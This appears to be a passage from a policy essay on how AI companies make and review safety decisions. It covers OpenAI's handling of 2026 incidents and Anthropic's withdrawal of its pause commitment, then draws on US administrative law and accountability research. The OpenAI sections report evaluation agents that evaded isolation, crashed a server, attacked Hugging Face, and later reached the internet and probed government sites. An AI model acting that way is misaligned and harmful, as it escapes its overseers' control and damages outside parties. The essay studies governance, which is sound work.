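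The rule gave OpenAI a good deal of freedom, even on a strict reading. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards, but it can continue development while it determines whether the model does. The word "specified" is also weak, because a company can specify a standard long before meeting it. Another part of the framework partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

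OpenAI had already interpreted an ambiguity in the same document in its own favour. In February 2026, critics said it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The phrase it relied on appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading had some support, because another table in the framework connects these safeguards with long-running independent work. But the framework gave nobody outside the company authority to settle the question.

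### Who decided what before the attack

The most consequential decisions came before the dispute over the Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes them using the company's own disclosures. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with one another, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

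These were routine operational decisions, and OpenAI's main procedures did not clearly cover them. The Preparedness Framework requires a review before deployment and allows one during development if the company's forecasts justify it. It does not require senior approval to restart an evaluation after a security failure. OpenAI acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning had not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general make its Safety and Security Committee responsible for overseeing safety practices. According to Not For Private Gain, the public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier failures.

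OpenAI made several further decisions after the attack. The table sets them out with the two earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff or leaders decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | Stopping "was not required" |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations | Staff had repaired the server |
| July, after the attack | Stop research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack |
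| 7 August | Pause work on a new model, Astra, wherever it did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical |
| Announced 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and hold back the largest planned run | The attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid research progress |
| 28 August | Start the large run again | New safety and security requirements were in place |
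| 1 September | Classify Astra as Critical, and judge its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 20 to 25 September | End one training run, then pause training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent had reached the internet |
| 1 October | Resume training | OpenAI had set two conditions: a confirmed fix and more security testing |

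### The first pause

OpenAI slowed work on Astra after finding that it might be Critical, although the model had not taken part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The halt was partial, since Astra work that met the new security rules could continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never paused parts of development over safety before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent.

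OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, four days after it had restarted the large training run for future versions of the model. The classification should have triggered a halt, but in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI can reply that it did more than the rule required. It restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the classification, and by the time it was sure, it had written and begun to apply stricter requirements. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reported that the measures seriously delayed research.

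Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising. By September, OpenAI had left the framework unchanged for 17 months, although it had promised to review the text at least once a year and had expected to update it before any model became Critical. This criticism is persuasive even if every new safeguard was sound, because the people who wrote the standard in August also wanted to resume training and knew which protections their engineers could deliver. If OpenAI had written the standard a year earlier, outsiders could have compared what it did with what it had said it would do.

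It is also unclear who made these decisions. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI refers to itself as "we" and does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the chief executive or the board's committee approved the restart. Outsiders can follow what the company did but cannot tell whether it followed its own decision procedure.

One change from August directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop.

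### The second pause

This arrangement was soon tested when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on the internet, which it should not have been able to do. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that an alarm sounded within 15 minutes, staff stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. The response was far quicker than in the summer, when weeks passed. The reported times do not show whether anyone suspended the run before ending it, so it is unclear whether staff kept to the 30-minute limit.

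OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It said the safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, which the incident had proved false. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. Because the safety case stated this assumption in writing, OpenAI had a clear reason to stop without arguing about whether a model was Critical.

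The conditions for restarting were also clearer than in August, although OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met them. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported the move to offline training.

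Procedure may not have been the only reason for the second pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Politicians and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. A company with the same safety case but less public attention might have stopped only the affected run.

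### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves out the earlier commitment to pause if protections were not ready in time. GovAI, a research organisation that reviewed the change, explains that this commitment followed from a broader promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place.

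Anthropic also dropped or weakened some more specific commitments. It had planned to protect its model weights against theft by governments once its models became capable enough. It now recommends this level of security for the whole industry without promising to reach it alone. It also raised the threshold for models that automate AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case when a model reaches it. The company kept its existing protections and added regular Risk Reports, along with a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

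Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

The old commitment was also less firm than many people believed, and GovAI points to a footnote that allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures, provided it also pressed the US government to act.

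Part of the change is therefore in the default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and needed evidence about its rivals before it could weaken them. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result when the evidence about rivals is good, but when it is poor, the old policy favoured caution and the new one favours continuing.

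GovAI raises several objections. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits that risk is high but defends a release will attract much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning and could have helped bring about collective action, the lack of which is Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing. Other companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might weaken theirs too. And if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

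The second objection is central to the disagreement. Anthropic's argument is strong if a pause would change only Anthropic's own position, but much weaker if it would also persuade governments or rivals to slow down. Nobody could know in February which was more likely, because no leading developer had tried a pause.

Despite these concerns, GovAI came to view the update more favourably. It thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. GovAI preferred the last option, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. This argument is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour in 2026, but it also implies that the company had let the public rely on a promise it was unlikely to keep. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding.

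### Who had to approve the change, and who had notice

The procedure for changing the policy was much the same as it is now. Under version 2.2, then in force, the board had to approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not need the Trust's approval. Anthropic could publish a new version as late as the day it took effect. GovAI's review does not mention a public draft or a comment period.

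Outsiders therefore had no right to advance notice, although the commitment was addressed to them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, did publish a long, detailed explanation. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause. Critics could respond to his reasons only after the decision was final.

The former OpenAI directors' argument for secrecy is weak here. Anthropic could have published a draft of its safety policy without letting anyone seize control of the company, and the old text would have stayed in force during a comment period. A month's notice might have brought unwelcome publicity or pressure from rivals and officials, but it would also have given critics a chance to propose substitutes for the pause while Anthropic could still adopt them. After version 3.0 was published, GovAI suggested requiring board approval for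 any deployment above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could easily have added that to the policy beforehand.

### What three cases can show about cause

Several safeguards were missing when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, so it is hard to tell whether the board failed because it gave no notice. Altman was also popular, Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and many employees held shares whose value depended on the company's survival. The staff might have revolted even after a month of careful hearings.

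The comparison would also have to include dismissals that succeed. Suppose boards dismiss 90 chief executives in secret and 10 after notice, and one dismissal in ten collapses in each group. Nine of the ten collapses would then follow secret decisions, even though secrecy had made no difference. Someone who looked only at the collapses would wrongly conclude that secrecy made them more likely.

Procedures that work often leave no public trace, which makes the problem worse. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony but notes that the reasons and dates are not public. If one of those delays prevented serious harm,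 it would be the best evidence in favour of the committee, but nobody outside the company could use it.

The cases support some narrower conclusions. The 2023 dismissal shows that legal authority and the agreement of every disinterested director are not enough to make a decision last. If OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 27 June 2026 and not restarted them, the agents in those evaluations could not have attacked Hugging Face in July. It is less certain that a better procedure would have led OpenAI to do this. A second reviewer might have recognised the danger, or might have read the evidence the same way. OpenAI responded faster in September, but by then it had changed its monitoring, security and staff expectations at the same time, and the incident was less severe.

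The effect of a written promise to pause is uncertain for a similar reason. OpenAI had such a promise and paused part of its work in August. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, after it had withdrawn its own promise. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, at least when its leaders think a pause is wise. Neither case shows whether a promise would make a company pause when its leaders want to continue.

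## Do advance notice and a chance to respond improve decisions?

There is fairly good evidence that a chance to respond makes people more willing to accept a decision, but weaker evidence that it improves the decision. American law usually requires a public agency to give a person notice and some kind of hearing before taking something from them, and to publish a proposed general rule and let anyone comment before adopting it. Neither duty applies to a private AI company that dismisses an executive or rewrites its safety framework, but the company could choose to follow either procedure.

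### A hearing for someone about to lose something

The leading case on hearings concerns George Eldridge, who lost his disability benefits. Past Paper Hero's *Mathews v. Eldridge, 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* describes a scheme in which the government gave advance notice, disclosed its evidence, allowed a written response and reviewed the case internally. Eldridge could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and he would receive all the missed payments if he won. He argued that the hearing had to take place before the payments stopped, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, according to Constitutional Law Reporter.

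In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court majority weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure. Eldridge lost largely because of the second factor. Medical reports settled most disability cases, so the majority thought live testimony would correct few errors. The government could also repair much of the harm from a mistake later by awarding back pay.

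A board could apply the same test before dismissing its head of safety for leaking test results. Her interest is large because the accusation could end her career. The risk of error is high because the case depends on what she sent, to whom and why, and she may be able to show that the recipient was an outside assessor with permission to see the results. The company has an interest in protecting its secrets, but it can suspend her access to confidential systems while she prepares an answer. All three factors favour a hearing before the dismissal. The company should also consider the effect on her colleagues, which *Mathews* leaves out. They may stop raising concerns if they think she lost her job for raising hers.

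The case for advance notice is less clear for a chief executive, who may be able to use the notice to fight back. If 20 of 100 proposed dismissals are mistaken, and a prior hearing exposes half of the mistakes, hearings prevent ten wrongful dismissals. But if notice also lets executives defeat 15 per cent of the 80 justified dismissals, by lobbying investors or putting pressure on witnesses, 12 people who should have left will stay. Even if hearings had no other drawbacks, they would be worthwhile in this example only if a wrongful dismissal did at least 1.2 times as much harm as a failure to remove someone who should go. The case for notice is much stronger for a head of safety, who usually has far less power to defeat a justified dismissal.

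### Comment on a general rule

Section 553 of the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out a separate procedure for writing rules, called notice and comment, because individual hearings would work poorly for a rule that affects thousands of people, most of whom have no personal facts to prove. The agency first publishes a notice, which, according to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, must describe the proceedings, cite the agency's legal authority, and give either the substance of the proposed rule or the subjects it covers. Interested people can then submit written evidence, views or arguments, and the agency may also hear them in person.

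After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and anyone may petition the agency to change or repeal it, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but it must state its reasons in the rule. According to Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), the law also exempts matters of agency management and personnel, so even a federal agency need not ask for public comment before dismissing an official.

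The table adapts both models to an AI company.

| Step | Removing an officer: hearing | Changing a safety framework: comment |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | The officer and the independent directors | Staff, outside researchers, users and the public |
| What the notice contains | The allegations and main evidence, without witnesses' names where necessary | The old and new wording, with a reason for each change |
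| How people respond | The officer answers in writing and in person | Anyone can submit evidence or objections in writing |
| What the board does next | Decides and gives the officer its reasons | Answers the main objections, then adopts, amends or drops the draft |
| What happens in the meantime | The officer stays in post or steps aside on full pay | The old text stays in force |
| When the company may act first | Notice would endanger witnesses or evidence | An urgent danger requires immediate change |

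A company that copied section 553 exactly would make two mistakes. The section exempts "interpretative rules", which explain existing law, and a company with the same exemption could present a weaker commitment as a clarification of the old one. The section also waives the 30-day wait for rules that ease a restriction, which makes sense when the wait mainly protects the businesses that must obey the rule. A safety framework restricts the company itself to protect other people, so the company should let stricter rules take effect immediately but give notice before it loosens them.

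### Do people accept a decision more readily if they had a say?

Psychologists began studying fair procedures in the 1970s, first in legal disputes and later in the workplace, according to *Procedural Justice*, a review of the field. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker led the early work. In one of their group's experiments, students played a business game, were accused of spying on their rivals, and went through a mock trial. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, while in others a single neutral investigator presented all the evidence. Participants generally found the trials with a lawyer for each side fairer and more satisfying, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want control over how their case is presented because it gives them some influence over the result.

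Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in 1990. They had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal set by an experimenter. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some gave it only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late rated it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of the difference.

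This experiment supports asking people early, but it also shows why people's acceptance of a decision is poor evidence that the decision is good. Comments that could not affect the decision still made it seem fairer, so a company could win goodwill by consulting people after it has made up its mind. Some experts think agencies already do this. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) quotes his remark among the doubts about the procedure's value.

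Employees react much like the students, though they still care about the result even when the procedure is fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, review research in which outcomes affected people's satisfaction with a decision more than procedures did, but affected their view of the institution that made it less. *High procedural fairness*, a study of reactions to decisions, describes earlier findings that employees' support depends less on whether they like the outcome when they consider the procedure fair. Staff who want a chief executive to stay may therefore still oppose a dismissal that follows a proper hearing, but be more willing to keep working for the board that decided it. None of this research involved stakes as high as those OpenAI's employees faced in 2023.

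It is less clear that the findings apply to the public, since most people will never comment on a safety framework or hear that anyone could. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019), a law professor's attack on his profession's faith in procedure, gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It sets interest rates without notice and comment, yet in a 2018 poll 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 per cent unfavourably. Bagley accepts that formal procedures may increase an agency's legitimacy in the eyes of a person whose own rights are at stake, but he doubts that they do much to increase it among corporations, which mainly weigh the consequences of disobeying.

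The Federal Reserve shows that an institution can be popular without these procedures, but it doesn't show that they add nothing. Its popularity may come from its results or from other limits on its power, and Bagley himself notes that popularity and legitimacy are different. His distinction between audiences is still useful to a company. A hearing will probably matter most to the officer concerned and to colleagues who know about it, while a comment page is unlikely to win over a rival or members of the public who have never heard of the page.

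### Who comments, and what changes?

Most research on the quality of notice and comment measures whose views prevail. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee analysed more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that businesses sent more than 57 per cent of the comments on these rules and public interest groups sent 6 per cent.

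Business also has an advantage in less public settings. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did. Large public campaigns may not offset this advantage. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, who disproportionately side with business-led coalitions.

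Other studies found less one-sided results. Maraam Dwidar's research, featured in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially when a coalition represents many different kinds of organisation. Walters (2019) followed every petition for a new or amended rule at three agencies from 2000 to 2016. Businesses may have filed more petitions than other groups, but he found little evidence that they controlled the agencies, which remained "largely unmoved and even-handed". These findings may not apply to comments, however, because an agency may find it easier to refuse a petition than to defend its own draft rule.

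Comments can also influence a decision without improving it. A company that persuades an agency to weaken a rule may have corrected a mistake or merely protected its profits. One way to tell is to compare what commenters predicted with what happened. Research that Bagley cites found that industry usually overestimated the cost of regulations, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The people a rule would protect often lacked the expertise to challenge those estimates. Comments can therefore make an agency's decision worse, despite adding information, if nearly all of that information comes from one side.

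An AI company that asks for comments on weakening its safety framework might have the same problem. Large customers and investors can pay experts to argue for fewer restrictions, while an independent researcher may have only a few hours of spare time. The company could invite particular critics, give them the relevant test results and pay for their time. It should also judge comments by their content, not their number, because one engineer's comment about a missing test may be more useful than a thousand identical letters.

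### Does notice and comment slow agencies down?

Agencies may also avoid a procedure that becomes too slow. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that courts, Congress and the White House had added so many requirements to notice and comment that agencies were looking for ways to act with less public participation. McGarity also blamed this hardening of the process, which lawyers call "ossification", for delays, abandoned proposals and rules that agencies never tried to write.

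Yackee and Yackee tested these claims on US Department of the Interior rules, comparing the years before and after rulemaking supposedly became more rigid in the mid-1970s.

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules that the department issued within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules that it issued within a year of the proposal | About 90% | About 65% |
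| Average length of a final rule from the National Park Service | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rules took longer in the later period, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that they took too long. The department still finished most of them within a year, and fewer than 1 per cent of the rules in the whole sample took five years or more. It also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year than before. The extra time may have led to better explanations. In 1959, for example, the Park Service wrote only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", whereas in 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park.

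Their earlier study, Yackee and Yackee (2010), *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for McGarity's thesis. Procedural constraints seemed to speed up rulemaking at first, though this effect might shrink or reverse for proposals pending for a long time.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study left out the time before an agency publishes a proposal. The agency may spend years preparing one that can survive a challenge in court. In a study of 90 EPA rules, this stage took four years on average, compared with a year and a half from proposal to final rule. Pierce also argued that the problem affects only the hundred or so rules a year with the largest economic effects, so an average across thousands of routine rules would hide it. He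 conceded that nobody had yet measured those rules systematically.

Bagley adds that the number of rules is a poor measure of their strength, since an agency that fears a lawsuit may issue several weak rules instead of one strong one. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not count rules that agencies never proposed because they expected trouble. Both sides may be partly right, since notice and comment does not seem to stop agencies from writing ordinary rules but may seriously delay the most contested ones. A decision to weaken a major safety commitment is more like the contested rules.

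However, much of the delay that Pierce describes comes from preparing for court. Judges may reject a rule that differs too much from the proposal, so agencies have to settle most of the content before the public sees it. An AI company that adopts a comment period voluntarily does not have this problem, so it can publish a rough draft, say which parts are uncertain and change them freely. A 30-day comment period would then add about 30 days plus the time needed to answer comments, and the comments would arrive while the company could still use them.

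### Does procedure protect the status quo?

Bagley mainly objects that procedures favour leaving things as they are. Each one takes up staff time, and even small ones add up when they all need the attention of the same few managers. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and new leaders may end the project before the agency can act. He also thinks lawyers overrate procedure as a cure for bad decisions, which more often come from poor leadership, too few resources or badly trained staff.

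The Niskanen Center, a think tank, notes that the writers Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have taken up the article's argument. *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (Kovacs, 2019) agrees with Bagley's critique and argues that reformers can find the law they need in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. McGarity, who made the complaint about slowness famous, still defends the basic model. In testimony to the US Senate, McGarity called it a "great virtue" that members of the public can take part directly in making policy.

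The legal scholar Aaron Nielson makes a more direct case for slow procedures. He argues that rules that are hard to withdraw can help an agency, because businesses will invest in complying with a rule if they expect it to last. Bagley replies that this works only under narrow conditions. But the idea fits safety frameworks well, because governments and other developers may rely on a company's commitment when making their own decisions. They have more reason to rely on it if the company can't easily drop it without warning.

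Whether a bias towards the status quo is harmful also depends on what the status quo is. Bagley acknowledges that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending existing regulations without the required procedures. A comment period would likewise have kept Anthropic's commitment to pause in force for longer. But a comment period before an emergency pause in training would let a possibly dangerous run continue. Companies therefore have good reason to require notice before removing a protection, but to avoid requiring it before stopping an activity.

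Bagley criticises procedures that the law imposes from outside. He accepts that any large organisation will have procedures of its own, and that to protect their reputations, agencies often adopt more than the law requires. But his warning about the burden of procedure applies to voluntary procedures too. If the same five executives have to answer every comment on every minor edit, they will have less time to examine the model they are about to release.

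### When notice helps the powerful

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 feared that he would use any warning to defeat them. Agencies face a milder form of this risk, since a published proposal gives opponents time to organise and threaten a lawsuit. The Department of the Interior still completed 88 per cent of its proposals in the later period, so opponents rarely stopped one completely. But opponents do not usually control an agency's staff, budget and information, whereas a chief executive may control a board's.

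This objection is weaker for changes to a safety framework. Large investors and senior executives will probably hear about a proposed change whether or not the company publishes it. Public notice mainly helps people who wouldn't otherwise hear about it, such as junior staff and outside researchers. If the company didn't publish the change, investors and executives would keep most of their influence, but many people who might disagree with them would lose the chance to respond.

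When removing an executive, a company could borrow the good-cause exception from section 553. The board would normally have to give notice, but it could act first if it recorded a specific reason, such as evidence that the executive had pressured witnesses to change their accounts. A general fear that the executive would object should not be enough, because almost anyone facing dismissal would object.

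The board could also give its independent directors confidential notice, the full evidence, and several days to study it before the vote. They could question witnesses, ask an outside lawyer to look for errors, and consider how staff and investors would react. This would catch some mistakes but not those that only the executive could explain. It also requires independent directors who do not already support the proposal. OpenAI's board had none left in 2023, so it would have had to consult someone else. A company with outside trustees could include one or two of them in the review.

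Each additional person told makes a leak more likely. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is about 81 per cent with four people and only about 60 per cent with ten. A board that needs surprise should therefore inform a few people who can test its case well, rather than everyone who might have an opinion.

If the executive can respond only after losing power, the board has to be able to reverse its decision. Eldridge could wait for his hearing partly because the government could repay him if he won. A board can keep reinstatement possible by appointing only an interim successor and leaving the executive's shares alone. If it appoints a permanent replacement on the first day, the hearing will probably come too late to change the decision.

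## Does having to state reasons improve decisions?

People tend to think more carefully about a decision if they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they cannot predict. Once they are committed to an answer, having to explain it helps much less and can lead them to defend a mistake. But written reasons also let other people check a decision, however the writer reached it. American courts have used them for decades to review the decisions of public agencies.

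### How courts review an agency's reasons

The basic rule, from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), is that courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock in the new company as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such ban. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court would not uphold the order on that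 ground, though it may have been a better reason, because the SEC had not given it when it made the decision.

Forty years later, the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) explained what makes an agency's reasons inadequate. In 1977 the US government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people who do not buckle up. In 1981, before the rule took effect, the road safety agency withdrew it. The agency had expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. It concluded that it could no longer count on the rule to save many lives.

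All nine justices faulted the agency for never discussing an airbag requirement in this explanation. The agency still considered airbags effective and could have required them if detachable belts were the problem. The carmakers' lawyers offered several objections to airbags in court, but the justices refused to consider these objections because they were not the agency's own reasons.

The Court listed four faults that would normally make a rule unlawful: relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, contradicting the agency's own evidence, and reaching a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. An agency that reverses an earlier policy must also explain the change. An agency may act on uncertain evidence, but it cannot just recite the words "substantial uncertainty", and it should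 generally explain why it did not look for more evidence first.

This test leaves agencies a good deal of freedom. Judges may not replace an agency's judgement with their own, and the agency does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative. Judges can also disagree about whether an agency has met the test. The justices ruled five to four that the agency had not adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts.

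### A test for a company's written decision

A company could turn these two cases into six questions for any important decision. Suppose its safety framework allows it to publish a model's weights only if they would give attackers no significant extra help. In an invented memo, staff recommend publishing a new model's weights in March because the model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. But outside testers removed the refusals in an afternoon, and the model then completed 6 of 20 attack exercises, compared with 2 of 20 for the best open model already available. In the memo, staff dismiss this result as "uncertain" and add that a rival plans a release in April. The previous December, the company had decided not to publish the weights of a weaker model.

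| Question | What the memo contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-makers rely on these reasons at the time? | Their signatures, dated before the release | Yes, as far as anyone can tell from the memo |
| Does it cover every important aspect, including obvious alternatives? | Nothing about offering the model through the company's servers first | No |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | A refusal rate that no longer applies once users remove the safeguards | No |
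| Does it rely only on considerations that the framework allows? | A rival's release date | No |
| If the company has changed course, does it explain why? | Nothing about the decision in December | No |
| If the evidence is uncertain, does it explain why the company should act now? | The word "uncertain" | No |

The company might still be right to publish. With only 20 exercises, the gap between the two models could easily be luck, so "uncertain" is a fair description. But the company could run another 200 exercises before March, and the memo gives no reason not to. Having to answer the last question might prompt someone to order them. Even if a better memo passed all six questions, the release could still go badly, because the questions only catch decisions that the company cannot explain.

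Companies would have to apply the test earlier than courts do. A judge can send a rule back to an agency, but nobody can recall published weights, so someone with the authority to return the memo has to check it before the release. That person should not be one of the memo's writers, who would probably conclude that they had considered everything important.

### When does expecting to explain a decision help?

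Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability" and have studied it in hundreds of experiments. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some gave their views in confidence. The others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half wrote them down afterwards.

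The researchers scored how complex the written thoughts were. A flat condemnation of the death penalty scored 1, for example, while an answer that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew their listener's politics moved their own stated views in that direction.
- People who did not know them, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.
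- People who had already taken a position mostly thought of ways to defend it.

Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and the capital punishment question had no correct answer to check it against. But Tetlock and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which accountable people were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave, and more willing to revise a first impression when the evidence changed. They also describe a harmful case, a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A research head who has spent heavily on a training run and now has to defend it to worried directors is in much the same position.

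*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People benefit only if they expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and do not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

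Later work broadly agrees that accountability can help, at least for individuals. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments and found many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the findings do not always carry over to public bodies. One reason for doubt is that the participants were often students. Researchers therefore adapted a classic experiment for professional regulators, giving them conflicting and incomplete information (reported on Accountable Governance, a Utrecht University site). Regulators who were held accountable remembered the information more accurately and did not give too much weight to what they had read last.

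*Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, found less encouraging results. Accountability sometimes led staff to emphasise the information their colleagues or superiors would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate. Staff could guess these people's preferences, unlike those of the strangers in laboratory studies.

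Many AI companies ask staff to justify a release to the chief executive. Staff usually know whether that person wants the release, so they are tempted to agree. A company could instead tell the team, before testing begins, that it will have to explain its conclusion to a reviewer chosen at random from a group of respected engineers and outside experts. The team could not tailor its reasoning to one person's known opinion, and it would learn about the review before it had a conclusion to defend.

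### Accountability for the process or the outcome

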